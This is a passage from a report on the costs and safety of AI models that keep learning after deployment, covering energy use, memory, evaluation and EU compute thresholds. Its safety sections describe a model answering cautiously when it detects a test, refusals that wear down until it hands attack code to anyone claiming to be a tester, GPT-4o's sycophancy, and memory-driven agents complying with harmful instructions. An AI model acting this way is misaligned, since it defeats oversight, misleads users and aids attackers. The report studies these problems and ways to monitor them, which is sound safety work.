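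A developer wouldn't have to train on everything. Cursor's five-hour cycles for Composer use billions of tokens each. Two billion a cycle would be about 10 billion a day, and one pass over that many tokens would need only about 170 accelerators in the example. Rehearsing as much old material as new, to prevent forgetting, would double the compute needed for the pass. A mixture-of-experts model with a tenth of its weights active on each token would need about a tenth of the compute, but just as much memory for its weights.

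The assumptions are fairly close to measurements of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured GPU power during training and multiplied it by 2.088 to cover other equipment and cooling. Their figures for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model give about 1.35 kW per GPU and 30% of the example's peak speed. At 30%, the learning pass would need about 2,300 accelerators instead of 1,700.

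### The cost of practice

The 32 MW estimate for practice is probably too low, because generating text often uses accelerators much less efficiently than training does. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and the longest replies delay the rest. If generation ran at 10% of peak speed and training still ran at 40%, practice would need about 40,000 accelerators and 57 MW.

The practice runs for Olmo's reasoning model averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that used them. The GPUs reserved for training sat idle about 75% of the time. The post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as the equivalent stage for the ordinary chat version, and generation used 87% of that energy.

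Morrison and colleagues' totals imply that reinforcement learning took about 19 joules per training token, against 0.85 joules in pretraining. The 19-joule figure is less certain because it relies on an estimated 600 watts for each GPU that generated text. If that figure is scaled up to the model in the example, a trillion practice tokens a day would need about 680 MW. A large developer could surely use less energy, since Olmo's generation seems to have run at around 1% of peak speed or less. The gap between 32 MW and 680 MW shows how much the energy needed for practice depends on engineering.

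Some of the waste is easy to reduce. In the Nvidia paper *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) measured GPU energy use at lower clock speeds. The best setting cut energy per training token by 28.2% and slowed the work by only 0.4%. In that test, generation and training ran on separate GPUs, and each group spent time waiting for the other, when it didn't need to run fast. When the two stages took turns on the same GPUs, the savings were 5% to 12%. These figures exclude the energy used by other processors, networking and cooling.

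Methods that improve a model's instructions or notes also take computation. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) compares the cost of taking a model with 8 billion parameters through three stages of continual learning:

| Method | What it changes | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions | 6.0 | $24 |
| Supervised training | Weights | 18.2 | $36 |
| ACE | Playbook of lessons | 12.8 | $46 |
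| Self-distillation | Weights | 40.6 | $81 |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | 75.6 | $151 |

The costs include charges for the text that a hosted model wrote for GEPA and ACE, but not for the text it read. These charges made ACE more expensive than ordinary supervised training, even though ACE did not change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning cost about four times as much as supervised training, mostly because the model had to generate its own training data, as in Olmo.

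### Memory for a million private copies

At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 GB. Training all of it with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. That comes to 1.6 TB, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. Three accelerators with 80 GB of memory each could hold the model, but training it would take at least 20.

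If all customers share the updated weights, the developer needs only one trained copy, plus duplicates to handle the traffic. Giving each of a million customers a private model would keep their corrections from conflicting, but storing the weights would take 200 PB (200 GB per customer).

An adapter with 0.1% as many weights as the full model takes 200 MB, so a million of them take 200 TB. Ordinary disks can hold that, and the service can load an adapter when its owner sends a request. Training also needs less memory, about 1.6 GB for the adapter's weights, gradients and averages, plus 200 GB for the frozen model.

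### Why private weights defeat batching

Reading a private model's weights from memory is a bigger problem than storing them. An accelerator has to read every weight to generate one token. If it reads 4 TB per second, reading 200 GB of weights takes 0.05 seconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.0002 seconds at peak speed. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

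Batching solves this by using each weight for many users' tokens as soon as it arrives. With 100 users in a batch, the reading time per token falls to 0.0005 seconds, which corresponds to the 40% utilisation in the example. Each user may wait a little longer, but the service produces far more text for the same cost. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* illustrates this trade-off with a faster version of Anthropic's service, which ran the same model with different batching and scheduling and sold about 2.5 times the speed for three times the price.

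Users with private weights can't share a batch, because each user's requests need different weights from memory. If the service had to generate all 100 billion tokens a day for one user at a time, it would need about 58,000 accelerators and 81 MW, compared with 580 accelerators and 0.8 MW with batching. The actual increase would be smaller because a model can process a prompt's tokens together, even for one user. A customer with a hundred agents working at once could also fill a batch alone. But for ordinary users, serving private models would take far more hardware and energy than the learning that produced them.

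Adapters largely avoid the problem. The frozen weights *W* are the same for everyone, so the accelerator reads them once and multiplies them by the whole batch. It then adds each user's small correction, *BA*, separately. For a batch of 100 users, it reads 200 GB of shared weights and 20 GB of adapters, 10% more than the shared weights alone. If each user had a private model instead, it would have to read 20 TB.

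Training an adapter saves much less computation than memory. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter in ordinary training, two are used for the forward calculation, two for passing the error back through the layers, and two for working out how to change each weight. An adapter removes nearly all of the last two, but the error still has to pass back through the frozen model. The learning pass in the example would therefore need about 1.6 MW instead of 2.4 MW.

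### What long contexts cost instead

A developer could leave the weights alone and keep each user's history in the context window. The history then takes up memory as keys and values, in the KV cache. If the example model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes a number, every token of history takes about 0.33 MB:

| What the service keeps for one user | Memory |
|---|---|
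| Ten notes of 200 tokens | 0.7 GB |
| Adapter with 0.1% as many weights | 0.2 GB |
| Private copy of all the weights | 200 GB |
| Context of 1 million tokens | 330 GB |
| Context of 35 million tokens (a year of one person's reading and thinking) | 11,500 GB |

A full window of a million tokens therefore takes more memory than a private copy of the model. With ordinary attention, the accelerator also has to read the whole cache for every new token, and batching can't share that work across users because each cache holds one user's history. For a model with typical dimensions, attention over a million tokens would take about 16 times as much arithmetic as the weights do. A 10-million-token window would fill the memory of 41 accelerators for a single user, which helps explain why Google judged one too expensive to release.

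Developers can reduce these costs, for example by letting only some layers use the full history or by storing the cache at lower precision. The service can also move an idle user's cache to cheaper storage. Even so, Epoch AI, which is optimistic about very long contexts, says that making them affordable would take a lot of progress in both hardware and algorithms.

Short notes take much less compute. A 200-token note about cents adds 4 × 10¹³ FLOP each time the model reads it, while one training pass over a 1,000-token correction takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, as much as reading the note 15 times. If the model needed 500 such examples to learn the rule, training would use less compute than the note only after 7,500 requests. Keeping the note's keys and values between requests would raise that number. A note will usually take less compute for one company's arbitrary rules, but a habit that helps millions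 of users is worth training into the weights.

Long contexts also require more compute if the weights keep changing, because a KV cache contains results calculated with a particular set of weights and an update can make it out of date. *LOCAL* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for agents that learn and work on the same device. In one of the setups that Sharma and colleagues tested, the system pauses replies in progress, loads the new weights and recalculates the caches. For a user with a million tokens of history, recalculating the cache would take the example model more than an hour on one accelerator. A service that updated every few minutes could use more compute recalculating caches for long histories than learning.

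### Serving and training on the same hardware

Training repeats work that serving has already done. When a model reads a customer's prompt, each layer produces intermediate results called activations. Training needs them to work out how to change the weights, but serving software normally discards them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ALCHEMIST*, found that recalculating them took 30% to 43% of training time, depending on the training method. Their system keeps them instead:

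1. It records activations only while the model reads a prompt. Recording them while the model writes would slow each new token by up to 35%.
2. It copies the activations to the computer's ordinary memory, so that it can clear them from the GPU if a customer's request needs the space.
3. It trains when no customer is waiting. If a request arrives, training pauses at the next layer until the reply is finished.
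4. When training resumes, the system either reloads any missing activations or recalculates them, depending on which took less time in earlier measurements.

Alchemist trained 1.26 to 1.72 times as fast as a separate training system that recalculated everything. The higher figure is close to the limit for reuse, because removing 43% of the work makes a job at most 1.75 times as fast. When the model was learning which of two replies was better, reusing the prompt's cache also cut peak memory by up to 47%. Replies to customers slowed by at most 3% on average.

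These results make a good case that separating the two jobs wastes computation, but Huang and colleagues tested Alchemist on one A100 GPU, with small adapters and models no larger than Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They counted training speed only while the service was idle. As requests became more frequent, the system had to clear more activations, and its advantage shrank. They also used random data in place of the replies that users would have preferred, so the experiment measured training speed, not whether the model learned anything useful.

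Another limit is that activations, like KV caches, go out of date when the weights change. Alchemist stores them for only one request at a time, and replaces them if the user's feedback takes too long. A correction made the next morning would therefore usually come too late to use the stored activations.

Even without reusing activations, a developer can train on hardware that customers aren't using. Services keep spare accelerators for busy periods, and mlechner argues that model developers have an advantage over other hosting companies because they can fill quiet hours with training and experiments. *ModelLess* (2026) describes two systems that use spare capacity for practice runs. ROSE runs them on GPUs that are also serving customers and moves them elsewhere when traffic surges. RLBoost uses spare or temporary GPUs and transfers half-finished replies if it loses a GPU.

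Spare capacity may cover only part of the hardware needed for learning. If the example's 580 busy accelerators made up 70% of the fleet, about 250 would be free, a seventh of what the learning pass needs. A real service would probably run at less than 40% of peak speed, so it would have a larger fleet and more spare accelerators. Even so, the spare capacity could hardly reach the 23,000 accelerators needed for practice.

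### Learning on a phone

A small model can learn from one person's data without a data centre. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) used an iPhone 17 Pro to train adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per weight. The model learned to predict a person's product ratings from their earlier reviews. The adapters improved its predictions as much as adapters trained on a server did.

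Training took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, a power draw of about 4 watts. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, but with a history of 987 reviews, the battery ran out before training finished. At the same rates, a single pass over 100,000 tokens, roughly what a person reads and thinks in a day, would take 17 minutes and use 7% of the battery.

The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, and the app had to stay open with the screen on. Memory was a harder limit because the operating system stopped any training that used more than about 6 GB, which ruled out a model with 8 billion parameters for histories of realistic length. The model also couldn't have learned the task from one person's data alone, so a server had first trained it on data from many users, and the phone added only the personal part.

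The phone used about as much energy per token as the example data centre would for a model of the same size. It draws little power because its model is small, so its low power doesn't show that local learning is inherently more efficient. Software could narrow the gap in speed. Geyko and colleagues repaired a faulty part of Apple's machine-learning software, which made training 1.47 times as fast and used a third less energy. Nine of the ten other software packages they examined had no accelerated version of the calculation this part performs, because their designers had built them mainly for running models.

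### Compared with data centres today

In September 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) was tracking 93 data centres built for AI, with a combined capacity of 17 GW, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They average about 180 MW each. The learning pass in the example would use just over 1% of an average site's capacity, and the practice would use 18%. At Olmo's efficiency, the practice would need almost four such sites.

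TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* gives the IEA's estimate of about 120 GW for all the world's data centres, with another 120 GW due before 2030. The agency expects their electricity use to double to 1,000 TWh a year by then. Running the example's practice all year would take 0.28 TWh, or 0.03% of that, so one model of this size learning continually would have little effect on world electricity use. But for a service that handled a hundred times as many tokens, the learning pass would need 240 MW and the practice 3.2 GW, nearly a fifth of the capacity of all 93 AI sites.

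Developers may not be able to get that much hardware quickly. The IEA says that shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment are slowing construction, and that some planned data centres will never be built. The memory chip shortage is a particular problem for continual learning, because private weights and long contexts both need a lot of memory. It makes small adapters and short notes more attractive, even where they work slightly less well.

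### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and learns all the time. Over 20 years it uses about 3.5 MWh, while training the example model took nearly 12 GWh, more than 3,000 times as much.

The difference comes from the amount of data. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, a brain uses about 17 joules for each token a person reads or thinks, while training the example model takes 2.1 joules per token. The brain's figure also includes the energy for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so it overstates the energy used for reading and thinking. But the model trained on almost 30,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in over 20 years, which more than outweighs its lower energy per token. A method that learned as much from far less data would save more energy than any likely improvement in chips.

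Sharing the model also reduces the power needed per person. If a million people used the example model, each would account for 100,000 tokens a day, and the learning pass would take 2.4 watts per person. However, every user would get the same updates, including those based on other people's data.

Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, aims for a single learner that matches the brain. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* gives Oak Lab's target as "a trillion-parameter mind" that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill the memory of 25 of today's accelerators, which would use 35 kW, or 1,750 times the power target.

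Reading the model's weights is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. At the example's efficiency, training a trillion-parameter model on one token takes about 21 joules, so 20 watts would be enough for almost one token a second. But that efficiency depends on processing tokens in batches, and a learner that updates itself after every token can't batch them. It would have to read all 2 TB of its weights for each token, which takes about 700 joules on the example's accelerators, or 35 seconds at 20 watts. It would then have to go through the weights again to update them.

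Reaching the target therefore probably requires either hardware that keeps weights next to the circuits that use them, or a network that uses only a small part of itself at a time. The brain does something like both. Engineers have built chips that work in similar ways, including Intel's Loihi research chips, which can adjust the connections between artificial neurons on the chip itself. But such chips would also need a learning method that works without batches at a much larger scale. Oak Lab's published results so far are about learning from noisy data, not energy use.

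### More electricity or less retraining

Continual learning would use electricity because models would be training all the time, but it would also save electricity because developers would no longer need to retrain their models from scratch. Whether it raises or lowers AI's total demand for electricity depends on how much data the model learns from and how often the developer would otherwise have retrained it.

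In the example, one full retraining takes nearly 12 GWh. A daily learning pass over all customers' tokens takes about 21 GWh a year, so it saves energy only if the developer would otherwise retrain the model at least every 200 days. A pass over a tenth of the tokens takes 2 GWh a year and would save energy even if the developer otherwise retrained only once every five years. With daily practice, the total is about 280 GWh a year, equal to 24 full retrainings, which is more than any developer does in a year.

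Updating a model can take much less energy than training a new one. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on a further 100 billion tokens took about 20 MWh, compared with 1,423 MWh for pretraining. An update can also do damage that takes more training to repair. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, training the 8-billion-parameter model on shorter texts cut its score on a test with very long inputs from 54.8 to 8.3. The developers responded with an extra training stage of about 35 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion in the example. Developers can get reductions like these without a model that learns in use, by training an old model further once a year, testing it and releasing it frozen. Even with ongoing learning, they would still have reason to start again when they wanted a larger model or a different design.

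Final training runs also use only a small part of the compute that goes into developing a model. For Olmo 3, experiments, failed runs and other development work used 82% of the GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs account for only 10% to 23% of the research computing budget at three major AI companies. If continual learning made final runs unnecessary but left the experiments in place, it would save at most about a fifth of that budget. It could save more by making whole generations of models unnecessary, but it would need experiments of its own. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, the kind of training closest to learning from experience, more than 90% of the GPU-hours went to development.

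Models that learn could also use less energy per task, by making fewer mistakes and needing shorter prompts, but total use might not fall. In a release quoted in Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*, the IEA says that power use per AI task is falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". It still expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity by 2030, as more people use AI and turn to demanding uses such as agents. Customers would also have more reason to use an assistant that kept getting better at its job.

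Continual learning seems more likely to increase electricity use than to reduce it, at least while models need so much practice to learn a skill. The increase could be small if developers trained models on a carefully chosen fraction of what they encounter. It would be large if every lesson required thousands of attempts, because most of the electricity would be used to generate practice runs.

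## Testing and monitoring a system that keeps changing

A developer that keeps updating a model has to pay for testing as well as training. Customers of a frozen model use the weights that passed the tests, but if the weights change in use, the test results soon describe a version that no customer has. Drift is a change in a deployed system's abilities or behaviour from what testers saw. At Davos in early 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine learning students are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". A model that learns in deployment mixes the two, and Transformer reported her warning that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid.

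### Six months with one assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users for six months. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default.

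Some of its users are security researchers, who discuss software flaws for good reasons. The assistant learns from them and becomes much better at exploiting flaws, although nobody meant to teach it that. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* gives a similar example, in which a model that learns from a law firm's work becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could use.

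The assistant's refusals also weaken. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are professional security testers. Suppose 100 users object in a week and 97 are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant learns to give in, because refusing annoyed the 97 honest users. The three liars reinforce this, because a criminal who gets working attack code is also satisfied. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant accepts the excuse almost every time, even though nobody has deliberately attacked its training.

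Repeating the original tests might not reveal the change, because the assistant could learn that formal, systematic questions usually come from testers and answer those more cautiously. The scenario is a thought experiment, but this part of it has some support from current models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a December 2026 news report, describes OpenAI's finding that more capable models notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour.

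### What planned updates have done to safety

The available evidence comes from planned updates, in which someone chose the data, trained the model and then stopped, so it can only suggest what continual learning would do.

The problem has been known since at least 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes training two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 then judged how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests:

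| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Safety declined unevenly across categories, and malware was among the worst affected, which is a particular concern for a coding assistant. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

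Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, come closer to continual learning because they made several updates in a row. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each, and measured safety with a score that combines refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. They compared ordinary adapter training with their own method, SafeAnchor:

| Latest subject | Ordinary training | SafeAnchor |
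|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8 over the first three subjects, while its safety score halved. A developer who checked only for lost abilities would have noticed very little. SafeAnchor prevented most of the damage, but the safety score still fell by about two points per update. At that rate, it would halve after about 23 updates. Each of these updates covered a whole subject, so nightly updates would probably be smaller.

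*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety training as ordinary catastrophic forgetting. The remedy that worked best was a form of replay, in which the model keeps training on stored safety examples and learns to match its original responses to them. Models trained this way resisted harmful requests better than models given standard training, but the tests covered only single updates to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

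Forgetting doesn't explain every case. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, and the model seems to have learned something broader from supplying bad code without a good reason. A coding assistant that learned from customers' accepted edits would see some insecure code mixed with much more good code, so the experiment doesn't show that it would also become misaligned.

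Pacchiardi and colleagues mention another case of this spillover, in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it bring up goblins more often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

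The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model had generally done well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. User approval had therefore helped cause the sycophancy and then helped the model pass its review. The imaginary coding assistant would have the same problem if its developer used customer satisfaction both to train and to check it.

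OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when other measurements look good.

### Testing the course of change

Ideally, a developer would test a learning system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. The safety check in *SafeAnchor* used 200 prompts and took 4.8 minutes on two GPUs for a small model. If a million customers each had a private model of that size that changed every night, running this check on all of them would keep about 6,700 GPUs busy around the clock.

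Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose studying how a system changes. Its full state is too large to inspect directly, so they summarise it as a behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or telling the truth). Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits rather than their genes and life histories. The profile leaves out individual facts and permissions. If the coding assistant memorises a customer's password, for example, its profile stays the same even though it has become more dangerous.

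The path that a profile takes over time is a trajectory. The proposed tests would work like this:

1. Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system in a simulated workplace and let them keep learning over many sessions.
2. Some copies get a fixed series of inputs, including attacks. Others deal with simulated users who react to what they do, or choose their own next task.
3. At intervals, evaluators switch learning off and test each copy's capabilities and propensities.
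4. The results show which profiles the system can reach, and how often it reaches them under various conditions.
5. Evaluators use the same records to train a monitor, which looks at a deployed copy's current state and likely next inputs and forecasts its later profile.

Switching learning off during the tests also addresses the Oxford post's worry that a system under constant evaluation would learn to pass evaluations. Making the simulated months realistic is harder. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that real memories build on one another, because what an agent learns in March affects what it does in April. Evaluators could invent a store of memories of the right size, but giving it the same chains of cause and effect would be much harder.

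The proposal is mostly untested. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working forecast, in which Bigelow and colleagues predicted how a model's behaviour would shift as evidence accumulated in its context window. That is much easier than forecasting months of changes to notes or weights.

### Why forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues take two possible limits from the mathematics of dynamical systems. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles with every session. A difference of one part in a million would grow to the full scale in 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 10 sessions.

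A system may also have several attractors, states it tends to settle into and stay in, and sandbox testing might never reach the bad ones. If 300 test copies all turn out well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 among a million private copies. Random testing is also likely to miss the rare inputs that lead to a bad state, and an attacker would search for those inputs.

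In both cases, finding a problem is easier than ruling one out. One pair of copies that diverges exponentially is enough to demonstrate chaos, but finding any number of pairs that stay close together can't prove that the system is predictable everywhere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is an open question how far either limit applies to AI systems, and suggest that developers design systems to avoid both problems. A developer could choose update rules that shrink small differences, could limit how much experience a system accumulates, or could pause and reverse learning when the forecasts start to fail. The last option seems the most practical because it only requires detecting that the monitor has become unreliable.

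### Limits on drift

The Oxford post suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers approved, with new tests if it moves too far. It is hard to choose what to measure. Comparing the two sets of weights takes little compute, but the size of the difference can be a poor guide to whether the model is still safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier research on "safety basins", regions of possible weights within which a model stays safe. At the edge of a basin, safety collapses abruptly. A small change near the edge could therefore make a model unsafe, even though a large change in the middle might do no harm.

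Measuring behaviour is more direct, and SafeAnchor includes a working example, at least for small models in a laboratory. After each update, software checks how often the model refuses 200 harmful prompts. If the rate has dropped by more than 5% of its original value, the model gets a short round of extra safety training, which takes about five minutes. The extra training was needed after 3 of 15 updates. These checks and repairs need little computing when customers share one model.

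Comparing each version with the original model matters because small losses compound. If a developer compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 1% loss each time, a hundred updates could remove 63% of the original safety without triggering a new test.

Two hundred prompts also test only a narrow range of behaviour. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A limit on how far the refusal rate can drift wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the model was agreeing too readily with people who weren't asking for anything forbidden.

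### Logs and frozen parts

Another Oxford proposal is to log in detail what a model learns in deployment, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. Storage would not be a serious obstacle for a shared model. If a 100-billion-parameter model changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, saving all its weights each time would take about 350 TB a year. Keeping 10 billion tokens of training text a day would add roughly 15 TB a year. Logging a million private models would take far more storage, even if each was a small adapter.

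Developers can already save old versions of a system and its training data. Using them to find what caused a change in behavior is harder, because a log lists the examples that went into an update but doesn't identify which of several million made the assistant more willing to write attack code. Keeping the data also means keeping customers' private work.

The Oxford post also suggests separating stable parts of a model, which would carry its safety behaviour, from parts that learn. Adapters and Titans already have this structure, but freezing the original weights isn't enough to preserve that behaviour. In the experiment with five subjects, ordinary training changed only the adapter, and the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 24.9. The separation does guarantee that the tested model can be restored by removing the adapter.

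SafeAnchor adds a stricter separation by finding the directions of change within the adapter that most affect safety, about eight per layer, and steering new learning away from them. This made each training step about 18% slower, and the full method scored 1.3 points lower on the new subjects than ordinary training. These drawbacks are modest, but the room for safe changes might run out over a long series of updates, and the five tested are too few to tell.

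### Checks on internal mechanisms

Tests of behaviour can cover only a few of the things users might ask. The Oxford post suggests looking inside the model to see whether the mechanisms behind its safe behaviour are still there. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check them after every update and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

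Research that Guo and colleagues cite gives some reason for optimism. It found that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in their internal activity, which would be fairly easy to monitor. But a model could learn a way around a mechanism that remains intact. Checking known features would also be easier than finding them and proving that they matter, which takes extensive research. Current methods rely on the model not changing, so the tool described in the Oxford post, which would show whether a feature had survived the last million updates, doesn't yet exist.

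### Reading notes and inspecting weights

Stored notes are easier to monitor because people and software can read them. If a million users' assistants each write 1,000 tokens of notes a day, a model with 100 billion parameters could read all the notes using about six of the accelerators from the hardware example. A developer can also filter what an assistant has kept, instead of guessing what it will learn from each conversation.

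Notes are also easier to correct than weights. If the coding assistant saves a note that anyone who claims to be a security tester should get attack code, the developer can delete that line. If the same lesson is in the weights, the developer may have to go back to an earlier version. If the model learned the lesson in update 40 and someone notices it at update 100, going back also loses the useful learning from the 60 updates in between.

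However, a system with readable notes can still become unsafe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an experiment with a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters. After the agent built up a memory of past work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights hadn't changed. Agents may learn simple rules about what tends to succeed from their memories, so each note can look harmless even if the notes together make the agent more likely to comply with harmful instructions. A monitor that reads notes one at a time could miss this, so a developer would still need to test the agent with its memory loaded.

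A bad note in a shared store can also immediately affect every assistant that reads it, whereas an update to shared weights has to go through training first. But the damage from a bad note is much easier to reverse, because wiping the store returns the system to the version that testers approved.

### The case for ordinary software practice

For decades, software companies have updated products while people are using them. They release a new version to a small share of users, watch for problems, extend it to everyone if none appear, and go back to the old version if something breaks. Pandey (2026) writes in *Your ML model passed every test* that the machine-learning teams that avoid trouble run a few practical checks before every deployment and keep running them afterwards. Even a frozen model needs continued checks, because its inputs change.

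On this view, the GPT-4o episode was a fairly normal fault. OpenAI noticed it within days, restored the old version and explained what had gone wrong. Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage. Frequent small updates could be safer than rare large ones, since a developer has fewer changes to check when something goes wrong.

Leading developers already release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI also monitors its models at most of these stages. Each update could go through the same stages, but reviews designed for a few major releases a year would have to become much faster.

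This works well for a shared model that changes in batches, because each batch produces a fixed version that the developer can test, release gradually and withdraw. But staged release works only if the developer watches for the right problem, and GPT-4o's trial with a small group of users made the faulty version look better. Gradual drift is also harder to spot than a sudden fault, because each version seems much like the last. Restoring an old version doesn't undo bad advice that people have already followed, and the fault will probably return if the developer resumes training with the same reward.

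The answer is much weaker for private models, because each has only one user, so there is no small group to try it on first. It is weakest for a system that learns from every moment of experience, as Oak Lab intends to build, because each change takes effect before anyone can test it. A developer could hold back each change until it passes a test, but the system would then learn in batches, as Composer does.

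## Laws, compute thresholds and outside monitoring

Whether a developer must get a changed model approved again depends partly on whether the law treats it as new. The EU and California mainly count training compute, while medical device regulators look at whether the maker planned the change in advance. The hypothetical model from the hardware section shows how much these approaches differ. Its original training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a daily learning pass over its customers' tokens adds 6 × 10²² FLOP.

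### What counts towards the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The example model's training exceeds this threshold before anyone uses the model.

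Learning after release matters more for a model that starts just below the threshold. If the developer had trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would have been 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the daily learning pass would take it past 10²⁵ in 17 days. Those 17 days may not count, because an explanatory passage in the Act describes the total as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities and keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrower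 reading.

The total includes training that changes the weights and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It excludes tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. Practice runs therefore seem to count in full, which would add another 8 × 10²³ FLOP a day in the example. It is less clear whether a reply to a customer becomes synthetic data when the developer later trains on it. If it does, some of the compute used to serve customers would also count as training.

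Providers can choose how to estimate the total, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, 30% is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 60 days of learning.

Stored notes probably don't count toward training compute, because writing them involves no training. Yet memory helped more than reinforcement learning in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, so a count of training compute can leave out the kind of learning that currently works best.

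### The one-third criterion

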